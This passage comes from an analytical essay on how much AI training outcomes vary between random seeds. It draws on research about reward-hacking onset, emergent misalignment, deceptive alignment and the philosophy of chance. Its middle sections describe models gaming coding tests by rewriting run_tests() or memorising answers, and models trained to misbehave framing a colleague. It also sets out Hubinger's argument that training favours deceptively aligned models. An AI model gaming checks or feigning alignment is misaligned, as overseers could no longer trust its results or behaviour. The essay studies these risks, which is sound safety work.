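For example, if π₁ is 30%, π₂ is 20%, K is 8 and η × A is 0.1, the logarithm of π₁/π₂ grows by 0.08, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.62. The gap is now wider, so the next step tends to widen it further. An answer with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears in a batch, and it loses probability as the others gain.

If the two answers start equally probable, the expected change in their probabilities is zero, but a batch of eight may well contain five of one and three of the other. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a toy model that had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Even when the correct outputs started equally probable, training ended up favoring one of them arbitrarily.

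A standard example of such feedback in probability theory is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The feedback in reinforcement learning is stronger because it tends to push all the probability onto one answer. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a related result for GRPO and two similar algorithms in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers, training is very likely to put nearly all the probability on a single strategy, though the theorem doesn't specify which one.

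### Waiting for the first discovery

A simple calculation shows how much the timing of a discovery can vary. Suppose a model finds an exploit with probability 1 in 100,000 per attempt, and each training step includes 4,096 attempts. The probability that a run has found the exploit by step t is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(4096t)

| Training step | Share of runs that have found the exploit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
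| 17 | 50% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 56 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |

The median run finds the exploit at about step 17, but a tenth find it by step 3 and another tenth still haven't found it at step 56. If a developer stopped training at step 20, about 56% of runs would have found it, even though all of them used the same recipe. With 100 steps, nearly every run would find it, and chance would mostly affect the timing.

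This simplified calculation assumes that one discovery is enough and that the exploit stays equally probable until the model finds it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many rewards an exploit needs before it takes hold. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers define an exploit's exposure as the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share that use the exploit and by the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 rewards per step.

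The tricks were too rare to take hold naturally, so the researchers first added them to the model's fine-tuning data. A trick then took hold in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, and by then it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

When an exploit needs hundreds of rewards, much of the luck averages out. An exploit that needs 300 rewards and earns a steady two per step takes about 150 steps, with a standard deviation of only about 9. In the example with the rare exploit, the first discovery takes 24 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. Sampling chance therefore matters most when an exploit is rare at the start. By contrast, the model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) already hacked in 56% of its answers before reinforcement learning, and all five seeds ended in hacking, at an average rate of 98%.

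Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that rewarded behaviours took longer to spread when they were rarer at the start. The company, which builds tools for training models, asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. "Midnight" was in 1.56% of stories at first and reached half of them by step 18. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories when training stopped at step 100.

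Prime Intellect concludes that models take longer to learn rare exploits, but that these exploits are still a risk. However, it gives only one result per word, and even "Tuesday" was 160 times as common as the exploit in the calculation above. The research group EleutherAI points out that a run is very unlikely to teach an exploit so rare that it is unlikely to occur even once during the run. Such rates are hard to measure, and EleutherAI's own method underestimated them by two to five orders of magnitude early in training.

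The first exploits may also be unintentional. EleutherAI studied a model as it learned to exploit coding tests, though it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. At an early stage of training, the model's written reasoning contained no exploit-related words in 62.5% of its successful exploits, compared with 17% later on.

The assumption of a constant probability is also doubtful, because an exploit competes with honest answers. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits became common only on hard problems. Few honest answers earned a reward there, so each successful exploit stood out from its group and changed the weights about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. Prime Intellect found that a secretly rewarded word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the official task was practically impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could steadily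 improve at it. A run that misses an exploit early might therefore get good at the task and become less likely to learn the exploit later.

### When hacking takes over

The largest study of this timing is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs with 33 recipes, on models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights. The models solved programming problems that contained one of two loopholes. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and the model could write its own version of that function. In the others, the model could memorise the answers to the examples in the prompt.

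Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers hack. If H_t is the share of hacking answers at step t, the onset is

t₅₀ = the smallest t for which H_t ≥ 0.5

If a run never reaches that level, they record its last step as the onset.

They trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes, using a different seed each time. They split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, compared the groups' median onsets, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average difference between the two medians, along with the error of a simulator they built to predict the onset without training the larger model.

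| Recipe | Difference between two groups of five runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first shuffle | 17% | 13% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 28% | 14% |
| Easy problems first | 9% | 10% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 27% | 8% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 45% | 18% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 40% | 19% |
| 64 answers per problem | 22% | 8% |
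| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 24% | 11% |

The values for the lower learning rate are probably zero because most of those runs never reached the onset, so both medians were the last step of training.

These differences give a rough idea of how much single runs vary. If onsets follow a bell curve, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.65 times the average difference between two medians of five. An average difference of 24% then implies a standard deviation of about 40% of the typical onset. The standard deviation would be about 15% for the recipe with easy problems first and about 73% for the one with hack-prone problems last. So the recipe affects both when the onset tends to come and how predictable it is.

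The true run-to-run variation may be larger. Deng and colleagues treat the exact order of the problems as part of the recipe, so their repeated runs all use the same order, which a new seed would normally change.

They also found that the initial rate of hacking doesn't determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the 50% level than models that had hardly hacked. Changing the learning rate, problem order or number of answers per problem could also greatly change the onset for the same starting model. These findings are consistent with Prime Intellect's result, because its word experiment varied only the rewarded word.

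### Predicting the spread

For each problem, the simulator stores only the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else, not the model's billions of weights. At each step, it draws random answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others. Because the draws are random, the onset of hacking varies across repeated simulations.

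Deng and colleagues fitted these rules to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated each of the eight recipes for the larger model 100 times. The simulator's median onset was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for a prediction from five real runs of the same recipe. It also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. A simulator can predict onset better than five real runs because five is a small sample, and a few early or late runs can easily shift the median.

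The simulator's advantage over five real runs was much smaller for early onsets, which a cautious developer would care about most. For the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, the average error score was 7.9% for the simulator and 8.3% for the five real runs. The real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

The researchers then used the simulator to pick four promising orders for the training problems and tested them in real training. With these orders, models trained 96.6% longer on average before hacking took over than with four standard orders. They also produced correct, honest solutions at a slightly higher rate before that point. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to relatively early hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

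The timing of onset in a single run is uncertain, but the distribution of onset times across runs of the same recipe is predictable. If a run counts as a failure when it reaches the onset before training ends, θ is the share of that distribution that falls before the last step. Suppose onsets follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 steps and a standard deviation of 40. If training lasts 100 steps, θ is 50%. If a better problem order doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, θ falls to about 11%, even though the loophole is still there. A developer could estimate this failure rate fairly accurately but could not say in advance whether the next run will fail.

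### Where the runs end up

Runs of the same training recipe can also differ in what the model finally learns. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a model, with three seeds each, and measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. The results varied more between seeds than between the two kinds of reward, and for one kind the effect changed sign between seeds.

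Reward hacking matters beyond the training task because it can lead to emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce an Anthropic study of this effect. They trained four models on documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tests, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model on coding tasks where those methods worked. Two of the models learned to hack with both seeds, and the other two did not learn to hack with either.

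The side effects varied more. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, Olmo-7B misbehaved 65% of the time with the first seed and 39% with the second. The averages across all the misalignment tests were close, at 12.8% and 10.0%. The researchers chose by hand which saved copy of each run to test, so some of the difference may come from when each copy was saved. When the prompt also described the cheating methods, the second seed did worse on the framing test, at 71% against 44% for the first.

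## Does training tend towards one outcome, and do larger models vary less?

Some training recipes give much the same result with every random seed, while others give results that vary. Nobody can train a frontier model hundreds of times to measure this variation, so researchers have looked for general reasons to expect similar or different results. They use the term "path dependence" for how much the final model depends on the route that training took.

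### Two pictures of training

If training is highly path-dependent, it can end in any of several stable solutions, and small accidents early on determine which. Suppose a network could solve a task with either of two internal mechanisms, A or B. If A happens to develop first, it removes most of the errors that B would have corrected. The gradient then hardly pushes towards B, so B never develops. Some mechanisms also have several parts that help only once all are in place, and a run may reach such a mechanism only if it has already built some of the parts for another purpose.

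With low path dependence, runs take different routes to the same solution. A run may first learn mechanism A or B, but it later learns mechanism C, which works better than either and replaces both. Something similar happens in "grokking", where a network learning arithmetic makes no real progress for a long time and then settles on the exact method. Low-loss routes may also connect solutions that look very different, so that training rarely gets stuck in one of them.

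The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares high and low path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk. Hubinger cites the hundred BERTs of McCoy and colleagues as evidence for high path dependence, along with the large differences between runs that are common in reinforcement learning. For low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking and some research that compares training with random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but considered both plausible and thought the truth could lie in between.

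Path dependence may also differ between training processes, in which case developers could choose a process partly on that basis. High path dependence is easier to demonstrate than low, because a researcher needs to find only one behaviour on which runs disagree, rather than show that they agree on practically every input.

How useful it is to test a model partway through training depends on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is high, a trait that appears halfway will probably last, so early tests are informative and early corrections may last too. If it is low, a late reorganisation could remove a good trait that had seemed stable.

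### What each picture implies for deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. A genuinely aligned model would behave the same way in training, so Hubinger asks which of the two the training algorithm is more likely to find. He assumes that training is demanding enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want.

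For high path dependence, Hubinger starts from a model with rough goals, such as an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it should have collected was always on that side. Training could improve on such goals in three ways.

- It could perfect them before the model learns much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each refinement of a goal brings less benefit than the last and learning about the world usually brings more.
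- It could replace them with the goal of doing whatever the developers want. The model would then need an exact idea of whose wishes count and how to read them, which takes many small corrections.
- It could extend them into the distant future. A model that wants coins for years to come, and understands its training, has a reason to do what the developers want for now. Hubinger considers this the shortest route, because one simple change immediately produces excellent performance.

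If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished solution matter. Hubinger considers two, simplicity and speed. A deceptive model can be simple because almost any long-term goal can motivate deception, whereas an aligned model has to contain a description of the intended goal or of where to find it. But the deceptive model is slower, because it has to work out each time that cooperating serves its goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, since selecting for speed seems to produce models that generalize badly.

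Hubinger thus expects deception whether path dependence is high or low. If that is right, high path dependence doesn't imply that the seed matters for alignment, because nearly all training paths could lead to deceptive models. Hubinger measures in bits how much selection is needed to get an aligned model instead. On a simple reading, 10 bits means that one run in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be aligned, so θ would be about 99.9%. Hubinger doesn't know whether the real figure is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

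In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Wheaton assumes that developers will pretrain a model and then train it to follow directions within ethical limits, and argues that deceptive alignment depends on four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. Someone could accept either argument and still expect most runs of a recipe to turn out alike. The disagreement is then mostly epistemic, about whether θ is near 0 or near 1.

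### Steering a recipe whose runs all agree

Even if every seed a developer tries leads to the same result, a deliberate change to the training recipe may lead to a different one. Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to a different solution. In practice, a developer would never find it by changing the seed. Picking out such a rare outcome takes about 50 bits of selection (log₂ 10¹⁵ ≈ 49.8), which a simple change to the recipe could provide.

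A brief change early in training can have a lasting effect. In one toy example, a small network learns to draw a boundary between two groups of points. If training penalises large weights for only the first 100 steps, the network ends up with a different boundary from the one it learns without any penalty, and keeps it for at least 5,000 more steps.

Some researchers wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path an ordinary training run takes hardly affects the outcome. Others would, because an early intervention had a lasting effect. They disagree partly about what the term means, but the distinction matters in practice. If ten runs out of ten are misaligned, training again with another seed probably won't help, but a brief change early in training still might.

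### Do misaligned models converge?

In experiments on emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule for fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No run fit the training data better than another and was also clearly better aligned. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 14.4 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful conduct, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions.

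How well a model had learned the bad advice predicted most of the difference in alignment. Models with a higher training loss, which had learned less of the advice, were better aligned, and the correlation on the 320 questions was 0.84. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached the same minimum of the loss, or different minima that all cause misalignment. They tested schedules on only one model and one dataset.

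A possible explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn. A model could fit the training data by giving reckless advice only about money, or by becoming harmful in general. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. If so, most seeds would produce a generally harmful model.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compared what happens inside three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The researchers ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in each copy by how strongly they contributed to a pattern of activity associated with misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives had been random, the expected number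 of heads shared by all three would have been less than 0.001.

These heads affect behaviour. When the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medicine copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that different training data can act through the same parts of a model.

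Nadaf found a likely reason in a larger model of the same family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The difference in its internal activity followed similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen something that the model already contains. (The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so this isn't a free cure.)

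Unlike these comparisons, an informal check posted on an online forum varied only the seed, fine-tuning a Llama model and a Qwen model with three seeds each. It listed the 200 features (patterns of internal activity) that changed most in each run. All three Llama runs shared 145 of them, including all ten that an earlier analysis had linked to misalignment. The three Qwen runs shared 158, but these included only five of the ten linked to misalignment.

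Rao and colleagues, who found that answer length explained an apparent immunity to misalignment, however, consider the evidence for stable internal signatures limited. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. Models that share a mechanism can still differ in how often they misbehave, so internal convergence is compatible with the different rates of misbehavior that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds.

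The models that converged also shared a starting point. Another pretraining run might produce a model where the relevant structure is weaker or arranged differently.

### Training as a random draw

Research on random sampling gives a mathematical form to the view that the outcome of training depends little on chance. It considers a much cruder way of training a network, called guess and check, in which software repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. Let P_B(f | S) be the probability that this produces a network computing the function f, given the training data S. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the same probability for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random batches of data.

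Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that the two probabilities are similar for several kinds of small network. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they classified every test example identically. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they estimated P_B with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

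P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few functions with the highest P_B. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, and that the training algorithm matters less. They did find smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and optimiser.

If this held for language models, the route would hardly matter. The seed still could. Suppose that aligned functions have 70% of the probability under P_B and misaligned functions have 30%. Guess and check has no route at all, since each draw ignores the previous ones, yet 30% of its runs would produce misaligned models. In general,

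θ = the sum of P_B(f | S) over all misaligned functions f

The runs turn out alike only if this sum is close to 0 or 1. So evidence that training resembles random sampling is evidence against path dependence, but not evidence that a recipe's runs will turn out alike.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) question whether the resemblance extends to practical networks, objecting that the argument relies on strong assumptions such as infinite width. For networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, they estimated how many weight settings fit 30, 300 or 600 training images and how well those settings do on new images. Gradient descent generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training data grew. They suggest this is why earlier experiments, which used different amounts of data, reached opposite conclusions.

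The shape of the network matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases. Large language models are both wide and deep, so we can't tell from the theorems which effect would be stronger in them.

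### Fifty pretraining runs

Pretraining has been too expensive for most researchers to repeat. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provided the largest public collection of repeated runs for modern language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

Most runs improved at about the same points in training and ended with about the same accuracy. Only two of the 50 were outliers, defined as runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both trained models with 410 million weights, and they were the only runs in which the loss jumped suddenly during training.

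Both outliers were models of the largest size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. Two runs picked at random from the 50 would be the same size about 18% of the time (9/49).

Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ to measure agreement between models trained with different seeds. κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75).

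*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models give to ordinary text. Models with 410 million weights trained from different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, while models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. A new seed therefore usually changes a model less than a new size does. But the comparison left out the two outlier runs, and an average over ordinary text could easily miss a rare harmful behaviour.

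### Ten runs with 7 billion weights

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated pretraining at a much larger size. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The models saw the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table shows results for four of their tests.

| Test | Number of questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
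|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The scores varied most on the shortest tests, and on the longest test the ten models scored almost the same. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from which questions the tests happen to include, as it did for the smaller BERT in Jordan's experiments.

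The spread stayed roughly constant as the models improved during training, and Madaan and colleagues suggest that their estimates may also apply to longer training. They tested only capabilities, on models without post-training, so the results don't show whether ten chatbots built from these models would be equally safe. They also used the same data order in every run, which removed one source of chance.

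These figures and those from PolyPythias come from projects that used different data, varied different things and measured different outcomes, so comparing them does not show that variation shrinks with size.

Zhao and colleagues compared sizes more directly, and their results suggest that a model's size changes which behaviours depend on luck. Runs of their larger Qwen model still split into two clusters, but only when the training mixture contained fewer multiple-choice questions. If this pattern holds, a frontier model might reliably do what small models do only with a lucky seed, but still vary between seeds on behaviours it is only just capable of. Nobody has tested this for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found more emergent misalignment in larger models, but that finding is about the average effect, not the spread between seeds.

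### What a developer can learn from smaller models

A developer who does only one full-size run can't tell how much results vary between runs of the same recipe. Repeating only post-training costs less but doesn't capture any variation from pretraining.

Small models can fill part of the gap by showing which settings make a recipe unstable and which tests give noisy scores. They can also help identify a bad run. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to how summaries of the weights changed during training. Versions fitted to runs with 31, 70 or 160 million weights identified the two bad runs with 410 million. But the warning would have come late, because reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

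Small models are less useful for studying behaviour that they can't produce. A model must be able to tell a test from real use in order to behave well only when it detects a test. If a hundred small models without this ability were safe, we would still learn little about how often a larger model might behave this way.

Even for simple failures, the rate at one model size may not hold at the next. None of the 40 PolyPythias runs at the four smallest sizes was an outlier. If those sizes all had the same failure probability, its 95% upper bound would be about 7%. At the next size, two of ten runs failed. That could still be bad luck, since a true rate of 7% would produce two or more failures in ten runs about 15% of the time. A developer who could afford only one run at the larger size could not have checked whether the failure rate had changed.

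## Can a computation that could be repeated exactly count as chance?

The earlier sections treated the outcome of a training run like the throw of a die, but a training run is a computation, and unlike a throw it can be repeated exactly. If the software adds every sum in a fixed order, a developer who repeats the run with the same seed on the same machine gets the same model.

### The case against chance

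Suppose the software accepts any 32-bit number as its seed, which gives 4,294,967,296 possibilities. For some recipe, let f(s) be 1 if the run with seed s produces a misaligned model and 0 if it doesn't. If the software is deterministic, f(43) already has a value, even if nobody has ever trained that model. It is like a distant digit of π that nobody has worked out yet. Someone who gives f(43) = 1 a probability of 10% is describing their own ignorance. Even θ is only an average of fixed numbers:

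θ = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(4,294,967,295)] / 4,294,967,296

In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer (2001) sets out the classic version of this argument before rejecting it. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the initial state of the universe settle every later fact. Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows both, could work out everything that will happen, so on this argument probabilities can only measure the ignorance of those who know less.

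The argument against calling a repeatable process chance is more convincing for training than for dice. Nobody can measure a throw accurately enough to predict it, but the training seed is recorded in a file, and anyone with enough computing power can find out what model it produces. A sceptic may also distrust the word "irreducible", since people often use it for uncertainty they have stopped trying to reduce.

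Many philosophers have agreed that determinism rules out chance. Asked how to reconcile the two, David Lewis answered that "it can't be done". Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defends this view by asking what role chance plays in our thinking. One part of that role is to guide belief. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, imagines someone who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, despite knowing that its last 100 tosses gave 86 heads. As long as that certainty survives the evidence, the person should expect heads with 50% confidence. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, reconstructs three of Schaffer's arguments:

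- Someone who knew the laws and the whole history of a deterministic world so far would be certain of what comes next. If chance is what such a person should believe, it is always 0 or 1.
- An event with a chance above zero must be possible given the same laws and the same history. In a deterministic world, only one future is.
- Chances must follow from the laws and the history, and deterministic laws only yield 0 and 1.

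All three seem to apply to a run with seed 43. The philosopher McCoy (2019; not the McCoy of the BERT experiments) also argues in *No Chances in a Deterministic World* that chance and determinism are incompatible.

### Why some philosophers accept chance anyway

Loewer's reply starts with an ice cube in warm water. Classical mechanics allows some arrangements of the molecules that would make the ice grow and the water get warmer. Physicists say nobody sees this because such arrangements are extremely improbable. If that probability only measured a physicist's ignorance, it couldn't explain why the ice melts.

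Loewer finds a better account in Lewis's own theory of laws, which says that the laws of nature belong to the description of the world that best balances simplicity and informativeness. A list of every result in a long series of coin tosses is informative but very complex. "Independent tosses with a probability of one half" is much simpler and still fits the results well. Such a statement can be part of the best description even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

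The same reasoning applies to a training recipe. Suppose 100 seeds give 11 misaligned models and the next 100 give 9. "About 10% of runs fail, in no discernible pattern" summarises the results and gives a good forecast for the next 100 seeds. The count stays steady because of the share of seeds that produce misaligned models, not because anyone is ignorant of which seeds those are.

Schaffer objects that the deterministic laws plus the exact initial state would make an even more informative description, because together they imply every detail of history. Glynn answers that this description would still leave out general facts, such as what tends to happen when a gardener crosses two pea plants of a certain kind. Similarly, a developer who knows only that f(43) = 0 doesn't know what the recipe usually does.

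Glynn also uses the peas to argue that chance is relative to a level of description. If both parent plants are hybrids for pea shape and colour, Mendel's laws give their offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. If physics is deterministic, the exact state of the particles makes that chance 0 or 1. Glynn thinks both are right, just as an event can have different chances at different times. Schaffer's case against this rests on the assumption that an event has only one chance at a time. On Glynn's view, θ is the chance at the level of the recipe, and f(43) is the chance at a level that also includes the seed.

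Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, argues that lotteries and card games plainly involve objective chances, so a theory can't be right if it makes the existence of these chances depend on what physicists discover about determinism. The dispute is partly about words, since *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, which defends deterministic chance, expects opponents to accept its opening claims if they are suitably reworded.

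Still, a frequency doesn't establish a real tendency. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, imagines two universes, each with 10,000 draws from an urn of half red and half white balls. In one universe about half the draws are red, and in the other 90% are red by a fluke. In both, 500 more draws would probably give about half red. So anyone who thinks θ is more than a tally of past runs needs a reason to expect new seeds to give a similar share of failures.

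### Why a spun wheel gives stable frequencies

The "method of arbitrary functions", which Henri Poincaré, Eberhard Hopf and others advocated, explains how a deterministic system can have such a tendency. For example, if a wheel has equal red and black sections and the speed of the spin alone determines which colour stops at the pointer, the result alternates between red and black as the speed rises.

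Suppose each colour takes up a band of speeds w degrees per second wide, starting with red at 600 and ending with black at 1,000. Suppose also that the person spinning prefers fast spins, so that the probability density rises in a straight line from zero at 600 to its peak at 1,000. Each black band then has slightly more probability than the red band just below it. Adding up these differences gives

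P(black) − P(red) = w/400

| Width of each band (w) | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

With narrow bands, red comes up almost half the time even though the speeds are very unevenly spread. Nearly any other smooth distribution of speeds would give the same result, which is why the method has "arbitrary" in its name. (On a real wheel the bands get narrower as the speed rises. A constant width keeps the arithmetic simple.)

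Strevens calls such a system microconstant, meaning that every small range of speeds wide enough to include several bands contains the same share that give red. If a third of the sections were red, that share would be a third. Rosenthal similarly proposes defining the probability of an outcome as the share of starting states that lead to it, provided the share is about the same in every region that isn't too small.

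But the method's probabilities depend on the wheel and also on the density of speeds being nearly flat across neighbouring bands. A trickster with fine enough control over the speed could get red 75% of the time.

If the smoothness of the speeds were itself a matter of probability, we would have to ask where that probability came from. Strevens relies instead on the speeds of people's actual spins, which are smoothly spread in nearly every long series. The way human bodies work makes it likely that the speeds in any further series would be smoothly spread too.

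### Do seeds work like spins?

Programmers design random number generators to turn neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences. If a generator does this well, seeds 42 and 43 give sequences no more alike than seeds 42 and 3,000,000 do, and any block of several thousand consecutive seeds should contain about the same share of seeds that produce bad models. The map from seeds to models would then be microconstant however training behaves, because the mixing happens in the generator.

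But people don't choose seeds smoothly, because they favor numbers such as 0, 42 and 1234. If a thousand developers ran the same recipe on the same deterministic system with seed 42, either all of them or none would get a misaligned model, whatever the value of θ. A developer who tries many seeds and releases the best-behaved model is choosing the seed by its result, like the trickster at the wheel.

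The starting weights are a closer match for the speed of a spin, because there the mixing would have to come from training itself. Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one weight altered about as many of a network's answers as a new seed did, so individual answers seem to depend on very fine differences in the starting weights. Misalignment may depend on coarser ones. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, small nudges left pretrained image networks in the same valley of the loss, so in fine-tuning, a neighbourhood of starting weights might lead to the same kind of model. Even if tiny changes in the weights could determine whether a model was misaligned, microconstancy would also require about the same share of failures in every neighbourhood.

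Researchers could test both maps with small models. For seeds, they could train one model per seed in ten blocks of 200 consecutive seeds. If the overall failure rate θ is 10%, sampling noise gives each block's failure rate a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A block with a failure rate of 25% would be strong evidence that the seeds aren't evenly mixed.

To test starting weights, researchers could draw 20 random starts, make 50 tiny changes to each, and train all 1,000 models with the same data order. If failures are finely mixed, most groups of 50 would contain roughly five misaligned models. If failures form broad regions, about 18 groups would be entirely aligned and two entirely misaligned.

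θ would still have a definite value if the regions were broad, because a training recipe specifies the distribution of starting weights, whereas people can spin a wheel however they like. But θ would depend more on the choice of distribution. Someone might also learn to recognise bad starting weights without training the model.

### Which runs belong together?

The value of θ depends on what is allowed to vary. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Strevens accepts that it arises for every account of probability that relies even partly on frequencies.

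Suppose that half of all data orders never produce a misaligned model, and the other half produce one in 20% of runs, depending on the starting weights. A researcher who varies both the order and the weights will find a failure rate of 10%. If they fix the order and vary only the weights, they will find either 0% or 20%, without knowing in advance which.

All the uncertainty about the next run is aleatory for the first researcher, but part of it is epistemic for the second, as it was for the forecaster who thought θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 equally likely. The training process is the same, but the researchers are asking about different sets of runs.

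Studies differ in what they hold fixed. Deng and colleagues kept the order of the training problems fixed when they measured the onset of reward hacking, and Madaan and colleagues fixed the data order in pretraining. Bethard wants researchers to vary the settings as well before they draw conclusions about a method.

Strevens groups starting conditions by the mechanism that produces them, so all hand-spun wheels belong together, however they are painted. For training, this suggests varying everything the random number generator sets and holding fixed the settings a developer chose for a reason. That matches the definition of θ for a recipe. But a regulator who wants to know how often a training method goes wrong across the industry must also vary those settings, because companies will choose different ones. When different classes give different probabilities, Strevens treats the choice between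 them as a problem of inference, not metaphysics.

### What could the modeller reduce?

Engineers who estimate the risk of structural failure also use the words "aleatory" and "epistemic". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They find the distinction useful because it shows which uncertainties more work could reduce.

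It can also keep an analyst from miscalculating joint risk by treating dependent events as independent. Events are dependent when the same unknown fact affects them all, as the value of θ does for two runs of one recipe.

On this view, the same variation can be aleatory or epistemic. A company that can afford only one run of a frontier model cannot find out what other seeds would have produced, so for that company the variation is aleatory. For a researcher with a small model and deterministic software, uncertainty about the result of seed 43 is epistemic, because they can train the model with that seed and see.

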